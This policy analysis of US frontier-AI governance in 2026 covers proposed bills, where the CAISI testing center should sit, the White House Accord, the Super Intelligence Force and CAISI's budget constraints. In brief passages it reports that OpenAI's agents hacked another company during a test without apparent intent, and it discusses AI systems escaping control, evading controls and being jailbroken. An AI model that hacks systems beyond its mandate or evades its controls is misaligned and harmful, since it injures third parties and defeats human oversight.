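Even an existing department would need time to put the bill into effect. It would have 180 days to write the rules for auditors, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire an auditor. If each step took the full time allowed, the first compulsory audit might begin more than 18 months after the bill became law, although the secretary could probably use the emergency power sooner.

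Most of the work would fall to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, objects that this official would have to license auditors, review incident reports, adjust the bill's thresholds and advise on emergency orders, while the bill does little to establish an office for the purpose. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had CAISI license the auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Romney's 2024 bill also relied on a new under secretary, whose title ended in "Artificial Intelligence Safety" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). The distinction between strengthening an office and creating one is less clear than the two camps suggest, because the FRONTIER Act would add a regulator to an existing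 department and might leave the department's own experts outside it.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it or after modifying it substantially. MeriTalk reported that the NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. Trump's executive order of 2 June also provides for up to 30 days of government access, but only if the developer volunteers.

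Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act in the new Congress. It would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, according to Crowell & Moring. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that its sponsors unveiled it in July, soon after OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Unlike an order under the FRONTIER Act, which could prevent a catastrophic incident, an order under this bill would follow one. A shutdown might still limit the damage from an out-of-control system, but it would come too late if someone had already used a model to make a weapon.

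The ROOT CAUSE Act is the mildest of these bills. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, introduced it, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, co-sponsored it. According to ExecutiveGov, a majority of the new board would have to vote to open each investigation, and no one could face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, also has no power to regulate airlines, yet its recommendations have led to many safety rules. But Congress removed the NTSB from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department freely. The new board would be part of CISA, even though CISA's own mistakes could contribute to an incident.

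All four of these bills have support from at least one existing constituency in Washington, but the parties find it harder to cooperate as the proposed powers grow. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. He has not signed on to her changes, which would require more reporting of safety incidents and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. CAISI may also lose its unanimous support if it is made powerful.

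### Which department should be the host

Commerce is the natural host if speed matters most, because CAISI is already there. Companies may also be more candid with NIST than with an agency that can punish them. The department's export-control bureau also has experience restricting dangerous technology.

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI from the Department of Commerce to Energy, Defense or State, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. They are concerned about Commerce's stated mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". If CAISI found a serious flaw in a model, delaying its release could cost an American company billions of dollars, and the official deciding whether to delay it would also be responsible for helping that company grow.

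The conflict is real, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Commerce's mission did not stop it from restricting the models of Anthropic, a leading American company, that June. According to Transformer, the later pressure on the department to restore access came from the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. They could still have put pressure on CAISI if it had been in another department.

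The Department of Energy is the best qualified technically, because its laboratories have both supercomputers and classified nuclear knowledge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose it for their evaluation program in 2025. But the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so an evaluator there might hesitate to delay a partner's model. Critics see much the same conflict of interest at Commerce.

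The case for Defense rests mainly on the NSA, which has cleared staff and long experience of cyberattacks. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Trump's June order already gives the NSA a part in deciding which models need special attention. It also requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and could use a model that finds secret software flaws to help. Its reviewers might therefore value an ability that a safety office would want the developer to remove. They would also publish very little, so outsiders could hardly check their work.

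The State Department could connect American testing with diplomacy, which would matter if the United States sought an international agreement on AI. But it has no laboratories comparable to those at NIST or the Department of Energy, so it would have to build most of its testing capacity itself.

Moving CAISI would also remove some of its advantages. Experts might leave during the transfer, and companies might want to renegotiate their agreements with a new host, particularly an intelligence agency. It may be more practical for CAISI to run general testing while Energy and the NSA handle the classified parts. H.R. 9363 already allows the center to run classified evaluations and requires it to consult those departments, so Congress could try this arrangement before choosing a permanent host.

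### CAISI's part in the 2026 model decisions

Critics object that more staff and a better host agency won't help much if nobody has to listen to CAISI. The best available test of this objection comes from 2026, when the government stopped or delayed several frontier models that CAISI was equipped to evaluate.

Commerce imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model at issue only days earlier and that its leader, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. Yet the outcome depended mostly on a contest among people close to Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic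 and government officials, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access.

CAISI had a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and CAISI may have influenced conversations they did not hear. Still, nothing in the account suggests that a test result decided either case.

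The episode also weakens the claim that the government could not act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria (ARI 2026). LawAI, a research institute on AI law, argued that even if the government had good reason to intervene, it had apparently been caught by surprise and had used powers that were never designed for frontier AI and might not be lawful. The affected company had no due process. The government could block models, but no law connected the people who tested them with those who made the decision to block.

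If H.R. 9363 had been in force, Fall would have had a right to join any formal White House process and to send his findings to the National Security Council. He would not have had a right to join private conversations between the president and his advisers, and they could have disregarded his findings. The bill also does not protect the director from dismissal, which is a weakness for an office that has lost two leaders this year. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for a president to abolish, and that stability could help it recruit. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center would mostly do what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

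The FRONTIER Act would have improved the decision differently, by giving Commerce a power designed for the purpose and requiring it to state its reasons, which Anthropic could have disputed. However, the secretary would only have had to consult the under secretary, and the bill states that the under secretary need not agree. If the secretary ignored a warning, the under secretary could do nothing further under this provision.

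Only the American AI Security Act would make a release depend on what government testers recommend. That would answer the objection more fully than the other bills do, but it would also make the system depend on the testers' capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identified the same difficulty in a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models but let developers release them if it ran out of time. If five developers each released six covered models a year and every review took 60 days, the government would have about five reviews under way at any time, before counting major updates. An office without enough staff to keep up would let models through by missing the deadline. More money therefore makes the most difference when Congress also gives the test results legal force.

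An office can have influence without legal force. Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute cannot regulate companies, but Transformer reports that it appears to have more influence within its government, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Trump could give CAISI's director similar access without a new law, though he or a later president could withdraw it just as easily.

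## The case against a new regulator

Trump and his advisers want people in government who understand frontier models, but they don't want to give it new power over the companies that build them. They think Congress has been right not to create an AI regulator, because existing agencies can already deal with most of the harm AI might do. Their allies in free-market think tanks also argue that a central regulator would favor the largest companies and that its rules would soon be out of date. Both groups worry that a new regulator would slow American developers while Chinese ones kept going.

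### What the White House asked Congress to do

The administration set out its position on 20 March 2026 in a four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, prepared its 27 recommendations, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). In one of them, the White House (2026) advised that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should instead rely on industry-led standards and on existing regulators that know their own sectors.

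This wording still allows some new offices. A rulemaking body can issue regulations that bind companies, which the testing center in H.R. 9363 could not do. The White House also asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models. Trump could therefore sign H.R. 9363 without contradicting the framework, but not the Sanders-Casar bill. It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act would contradict it, because the act would give new rulemaking power to an existing department.

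The recommendation relies on existing regulators for "sector-specific AI applications", such as software that reads X-rays, but a frontier model belongs to no sector while a company is training it. The framework would also stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress followed both recommendations, no federal or state regulator would have specific authority over how companies develop frontier models.

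### Existing agencies and the harms they cover

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended relying on existing agencies in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He pointed out that the regulators of cars, medical products and consumer goods can already get unsafe products recalled, whether or not they contain AI. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that Tesla's Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. That month the Federal Trade Commission also barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years, because the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Neither agency needed a new AI law, and the car regulator probably understood the risks of a driving system better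 than an AI agency would have.

The Trump administration has been organizing existing agencies to do this work. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and set enforcement priorities, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In June, Trump had told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

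Existing law works best when a person has misused AI or a company has sold a faulty product. It is less clear what the law can do about a model that causes harm on its own. The main federal computer-crime statute punishes intentional break-ins, so it plainly covers a criminal who hacks a hospital with an AI tool. But in July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a test, apparently without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A victim of such an attack could sue for negligence, but only after the harm was done.

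### Incumbents, aging rules and China

Thierer and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, argued in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that licensing would protect established companies from competition. Some evidence from Europe supports them. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the European Union began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent and were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which raised concentration in the vendor market by 17 percent. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors.

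Whether an AI regulator would have this effect depends on which companies it covers. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of the largest developers, so a start-up would avoid that cost. The Sanders-Casar threshold is much lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Training a model of that size takes about seven million hours of H100 time, which would cost $14 million to $21 million to rent at $2 to $3 an hour. The bill could therefore cover well-funded start-ups too.

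Not all large companies act as if oversight would help them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had opposed a draft of Trump's June order on AI that proposed only a voluntary system, while OpenAI had supported it.

There is also good evidence for the argument that rules age quickly. American safety standards for cars long required separate high and low beams, which kept out adaptive headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver. Drivers in Europe already had them when Toyota petitioned for a change in 2013. The car regulator did not allow them until February 2022, after Congress had ordered it to act. AI has changed much faster. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risk, noted in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more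 computing power while it answers. A rule based on the computing power used in training would not account for those gains.

The speed of technical change is a good reason not to write technical details into law. It is a weaker objection to a general power to stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, because officials could use that power however the technology changed. Companies can revise voluntary standards faster than an agency can revise its rules, but they can also abandon those standards just as quickly.

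The main argument from Trump's supporters concerns China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He argued that America's adversaries would pose more danger if the country fell behind and would be easier to deal with if it led. Trump also says that excessive oversight would weaken the United States against China and that he doesn't want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026).

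How much delay matters depends on the size of the American lead over China. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The open-ended pause in the Sanders-Casar bill could use up all of that lead. A 60-day review before release would use up much less of it, since during the review the developer could keep training its next model and the government could already be using the new one. The administration has already accepted some delay by holding back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI this year. A lead over China also would not stop an American model from escaping its developer's control.

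### Executive Order 14409

Trump began to build an alternative to a regulator with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for government access. The test must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Under the framework, the government would get access to a covered model up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defenses early.

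Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump ruled that out in section 3(c), under which nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

This clause only prevents officials from using the order as a basis for licensing. It cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing law. Another section preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use its export controls to take Anthropic's models offline in the same month that Trump rejected mandatory approval. Developers can release a model without a license, but they cannot be sure that the government will let them keep it on the market.

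The voluntary framework was due by 1 August. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the general terms on which the government and companies cooperate. Unless those terms are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competing developers alike.

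### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document describes four layers of control at each company, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator examines it, and an independent board committee oversees the process. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, although his company lets CAISI test its models.

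The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing". It moved the administration further from government oversight, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out. In June Trump had set up a way for officials to examine models before release, but the accord relies mostly on companies and the auditors they hire.

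In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former staff member of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticized the accord's wording. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, but the accord's signers say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use the firmer "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards. The critic also found the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023.

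The administration has since answered part of this criticism by setting deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after meeting the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds. The White House did not announce a penalty for missing a deadline.

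Defenders of the accord can reply that companies could start work on these controls at once, while a bill would have taken months or years to pass. A voluntary promise can also gain some legal force, because the FTC can take action against companies that deceive consumers and has often done so when companies broke public promises about privacy. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models, the FTC might be able to act. It would have much more trouble acting on a statement about what companies "should" do.

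### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and made Clayton its chair. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

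The force's charter, which The Wall Street Journal described, leaves the industry mainly responsible for managing risk. The force must review how the government learns about hacks, breaches and similar incidents, and recommend ways to respond better under existing legal powers. It has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks and opportunities and what role the federal government should play.

The task force first met on 15 October. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, it decided to commission a study from the president's outside science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It also agreed to develop a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks (ways users get around a model's safeguards). The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

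Clayton said the next day that the force had set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That gives the force some part in following up on the companies' promises, but neither Trump's announcement nor the published accounts of the charter give it power to inspect or punish companies. Some of its members have such powers in their regular jobs. Ferguson's FTC, for instance, can sue companies, but it could do so before the force existed.

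Democrats doubt that Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" can do much. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

### Clayton's comparison with finance

Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, expects the government and AI companies to work together to develop ways of managing risk. He compares this with finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista.

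Banking shows how companies can model their own risks while regulators check the results. In the late 1990s, American bank regulators began letting large banks use their own statistical models to decide how much capital they needed to cover trading losses, since the banks knew their own business best. Each bank estimated a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate estimate two or three times. If they exceeded it five times or more, regulators could make the bank hold more capital.

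An AI developer could similarly predict how often its agents would try to evade their controls, and the government could compare the prediction with what happened. But bank regulators had legal access to the banks' records and could impose higher capital requirements. The SEC also has powers that the Super Intelligence Force lacks. It brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions under chairman Jay Clayton, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

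The SEC has also tried voluntary supervision. In 2004 it let the largest investment banks opt into a program under which it supervised the whole company and accepted the bank's own risk models. Of the banks that joined, Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and Lehman Brothers failed that September. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, ended the program the same month, saying it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". Compulsory supervision did not guarantee safety either, as Washington Mutual, a savings bank under a federal regulator, also failed that September.

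The accord's four layers also closely resemble how public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. Congress made much of that system compulsory in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned that its outside auditor had approved misleading accounts. The same law created a board to inspect auditors, who might otherwise be lenient with the companies that pay them. Under the accord, AI companies will choose and pay their auditors, and no one will inspect those auditors. If Clayton followed the example of finance fully, he would recommend something like the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would license auditors.

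### What the 120-day report could change

The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement. No version had appeared by early December, and the charter allows an extension.

The report cannot create legal duties, but it could lead to some. The force's charter reportedly calls for it to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. That requirement would probably need an act of Congress. Trahan wants more reporting of safety incidents, so a recommendation from Trump's advisers could give both parties something to agree on. It would also make a veto less likely.

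The force could also become more permanent, since its charter allows the administration to transfer its work to a government agency. Similarly, George W. Bush set up the Office of Homeland Security by executive order in 2001, before Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. CAISI or an intelligence agency could take over the force's functions without gaining any new power over companies, which would be consistent with the March framework. But the force must also report on the possible consequences of excessive regulation, and it could conclude that voluntary commitments are enough.

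## Whether money is the obstacle

Trump's advisers oppose a new regulator, but at least one of them wants CAISI, the existing testing office, to have more money. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had asked him about it, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year. It gets $10 million, as it did in each of the previous two years.

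If officials of both parties want an office to have more money and its budget doesn't grow, either the budget process is stopping them or they want other things more. CAISI's budget is small enough to trace through the whole process.

### The four sums

Four different sums appear in accounts of CAISI's funding, and the center can spend only the first two.

| Sum | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
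|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | Appropriation for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Continues at the same rate under a stopgap law |
| $10 million in total | Loan spread over two years | Adds about $5 million this year |
| $20 million a year | Authorization in H.R. 9363 for 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee, not law |
| $100 million a year | Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn without a vote |

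Congress gave the 2026 amount in the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending law. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the center but could not easily spend more, because agencies normally follow these statements closely.

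CAISI's budget was $10 million for three years in a row, but Congress chose that figure only twice. It never passed regular spending bills for fiscal 2025. Instead, in March 2025 it extended the previous year's levels, including CAISI's $10 million, to the end of the fiscal year. Trump signed the 2026 spending law on 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. That was months before the fight over Anthropic's models and before OpenAI's agents hacked another company. The 2027 budget is the first in which Congress can respond to either event.

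The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help civilian agencies replace outdated technology. Transformer reports that the loan brings CAISI's funding this year to about $15 million. According to MeriTalk, the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, has since February 2024 required new borrowers to repay at least half, and since May 2025 has given priority to full repayment. It can still accept partial repayment for urgent cybersecurity and technology projects.

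If CAISI had to repay the whole loan, it would give up the equivalent of a full year's appropriation. If it repaid over five years, that would be $2 million a year, a fifth of its regular budget. A loan makes sense for an agency that replaces an expensive old computer system, because the savings can cover the repayments, but testing AI models produces no such savings. The fund would also struggle to lend on this scale again. Both chambers' committees propose to give it $5 million for 2027, so a second loan of the same size to CAISI would use up two years of the fund's new appropriations at that level.

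### The House ceiling on authorizations

An authorization provides no money, so keeping its figure low does not in itself save any. When the House Science Committee considered Obernolte's bill in June, he called its $20 million "insufficient" for the work the bill would give the center, but he withdrew his amendment to raise the amount to $100 million.

Accounts differ on what happened to the larger figure. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered the amendment in public, then withdrew it, saying he was unsure of the right amount. Transformer, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reported that a procedural rule had stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. They said the rule kept bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI.

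The rule is probably "Cut-Go" in the House Majority Leader's *119th Congress Floor Protocols*, the guidelines by which Republican leaders decide which bills reach the House floor. A bill that authorizes money for a new office, or more money for an existing one, must also reduce the authorization for some current program by the same amount. The bill is exempt if the amount it authorizes is no higher than the latest enacted appropriation or the amount in the latest regular spending bill that the House Appropriations Committee has passed.

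CAISI's latest enacted appropriation was $10 million. If its ceiling was $20 million, that number must have come from the 2027 spending bill, which the House Appropriations Committee approved in May. That would mean House appropriators had already agreed to double the center's budget. This is an inference, because Transformer does not name the rule, but no other part of the protocols would produce a ceiling that depends on the appropriators.

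The protocols apply to scheduling bills for the floor and do not stop a member from offering an amendment in committee, so Obernolte was free to propose $100 million. But if the committee had adopted his amendment, the bill would have needed cuts to other programs or a waiver from the leadership. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, seemed to have this in mind when he said he supported a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". Members often offer an amendment to make a point and then withdraw it. If Obernolte withdrew his because of the ceiling, both accounts can be right about the main facts. Transformer's sources may have meant other amendments when they said that the rule had stopped amendments before introduction.

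A larger figure would also have made it harder to use the House's quick procedure for uncontroversial bills. Under Republican conference rules, leaders are not supposed to use that procedure for a bill with an estimated cost above $100 million unless the bill makes equal cuts elsewhere, though a majority of the elected Republican leaders can waive the rule. H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million a year for six years, or $120 million in total. An official estimate might be lower, since agencies often spend money more slowly than Congress authorizes it. At $100 million a year, the bill would have authorized $600 million.

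These limits were not designed with AI in mind. According to the protocols, the offset requirement comes from a Republican policy of 2010, and a 2012 version from the House Majority Leader has almost the same wording. But the limits are harder on new offices than on old ones, because an established program can keep last year's authorization without an offset, while the sponsors of a new one have to find a program to cut and then face the members who support that program.

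The ceiling explains the $20 million in the bill much better than it explains the $10 million in CAISI's budget. Appropriators have funded the center for three years under NIST's general authority, without a law dedicated to it, and could increase its funding the same way. The ceiling also does not explain why H.R. 9363 has stalled. The committee kept the figure low enough to comply, but the House still does not appear to have voted on the bill.

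### Competing inside a fixed total

Congress divides most of its annual spending among 12 bills, each with a fixed total. CAISI's money is in the bill for commerce, justice and science. Once that total is set, appropriators can increase funding for one program only by taking it from another in the same bill. The Congressional Research Service's *House Offset Amendments to Appropriations Bills* explains that a member who wants to add money for one activity on the House floor normally has to propose an equal cut to another, because an amendment that exceeds the bill's total is open to a procedural objection.

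The Senate Appropriations Committee proposes a total of $81.06 billion for 2027, and CAISI's current $10 million would be about 0.012 percent of that. The committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $11.5 billion for the FBI, which would spend the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in less than eight hours. The bill would also give NASA $24.9 billion and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau $414 million.

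Appropriators cannot put off funding some of these competitors. The Constitution requires a census every ten years, and its cost rises sharply as the count approaches. The draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would give the Census Bureau about $1.94 billion to prepare for the 2030 census. That is roughly $400 million more than it has now, an increase about 40 times the size of CAISI's budget.

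The House bill is smaller, at $77.34 billion, which is $670 million below the 2026 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The committee approved it by 32 votes to 28. Whatever each chamber prefers for CAISI, the center's final figure will not be certain until they settle a $3.7 billion difference over the whole bill.

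How much the fixed total matters depends on where the money would come from. Raising CAISI's budget to $100 million would take another $90 million, which is less than 0.4 percent of NASA's proposed budget but more than a fifth of the export-control bureau's. The money would be hardest to find within NIST. House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate that the House bill would cut NIST's main research account by $119 million, to $725 million, excluding members' local projects. If CAISI's increase also came from that account, the laboratories that develop measurements and standards for other technologies would lose another $90 million.

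But CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million, ARI noted, while NIST's total rose from $1.16 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. Nearly all of that growth went to earmarks, projects that individual members choose, often in their own states or districts. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding*, put NIST's earmarks at $662 million. Congress could have raised CAISI's budget to $100 million that year by spending 14 percent less on earmarks.

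NASA's budget shows that Congress can find money for a program it cares about. Trump asked for $18.8 billion for the agency in 2027, but the House committee approved $24.4 billion, SpacePolicyOnline reported in *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Republicans had also given NASA $10 billion for human exploration in their 2025 budget law, outside the annual spending bills and their fixed totals. Around $2 billion of that falls in fiscal 2027. NASA has large centers and contractors in many states, so many members have a local reason to protect it, while few have such a reason to protect CAISI.

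The administration's budget fits poorly with what Kratsios told the House committee. The administration requested $854 million for NIST in 2027, which would be a cut of about 28 percent, leaving out earmarks, which the White House does not request. It could still protect CAISI within a smaller NIST, but NIST's director would have much less money available to help CAISI.

### What a stopgap does to a small office

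Congress has not finished any of its twelve spending bills for 2027. By 30 November the House had passed three and the Senate none, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap that Trump signed in September keeps the government open until 11 December, and as of early December the parties had not agreed on what would follow.

Another stopgap is the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said his colleagues were discussing one that would last until "sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House is planning for one that ends on 31 March. According to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to leave all the 2027 bills to the new Congress, in which her party will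 have more leverage. Some Democrats also want to use the deadline to restrict spending on the war with Iran. CAISI's budget therefore depends on a dispute unrelated to AI. If the dispute led to a shutdown, many of NIST's employees would probably have to stop work.

Under a stopgap until 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year, CAISI would have about $5 million to spend, apart from its loan. If Congress then gave it $20 million for the whole year, the center would have six months to use the remaining $15 million. Congress usually lets NIST carry research money into later years, so the center would not have to waste it. But CAISI could not safely offer permanent jobs in the autumn based on an increase that might never come, and by spring some candidates would have taken other jobs.

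An agency that doesn't exist yet is in a worse position, because it has no earlier budget to continue. CAISI could keep working on its old budget if Congress passed H.R. 9363 this month, though without the extra money the bill authorizes. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, which seems unlikely, the Department of Artificial Intelligence would have nothing to spend until Congress made an exception for it.

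Such exceptions, known as anomalies, are common, and they show which programs an administration considers too important to wait. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, reported that the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of them on 23 November. The largest requests Rosenberg describes are for submarines and for Golden Dome, Trump's missile defense program. The administration also requested $70 million for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to watch for infectious diseases and biological threats, so the list was not limited to weapons or billion-dollar programs. Rosenberg mentions no request for CAISI. A request of a few million dollars could have escaped the press, but if there was none, the White House passed up an easy chance to get the center the resources that Kratsios said it needed.

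Stopgap funding bills delay new bodies, but they rarely explain a stall that lasts for years. The 2026 spending law was almost four months late, yet it passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Congress could have included a funding increase for CAISI in it.

### Pay and the limit on experts

Kratsios wants CAISI to attract experts from private jobs for "tours of duty", limited periods of government work. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that.

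H.R. 9363 allows 15 expert posts, each paid up to the vice president's official salary of roughly $290,000. Filling them all at that salary would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, almost half of CAISI's regular budget, which must also pay for other staff and computing. Without a larger appropriation, the center might not be able to afford all 15.

With $100 million, the main constraint would be the limit on experts rather than money. The 15 salaries would take less than 5 percent of the budget, but the center could not pay a sixteenth expert the higher rate. It could still buy computing power, hire contractors and recruit more people at ordinary federal pay, but the scarcest specialists would be the hardest to get. Obernolte's other withdrawn amendment, which would have removed the limit on experts, therefore matters almost as much as the one on money.

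No plausible federal salary will match AI companies' pay, so CAISI also has to recruit people who want the work for other reasons. Some may accept a lower salary for a year or two to see several companies' unreleased models or to work with classified information. They may be less willing to leave a secure job for an office that has lost two leaders this year and whose funding is guaranteed only until 11 December. A multiyear authorization would help a little by showing that Congress intends to keep the center, though its funding would still depend on annual appropriations.

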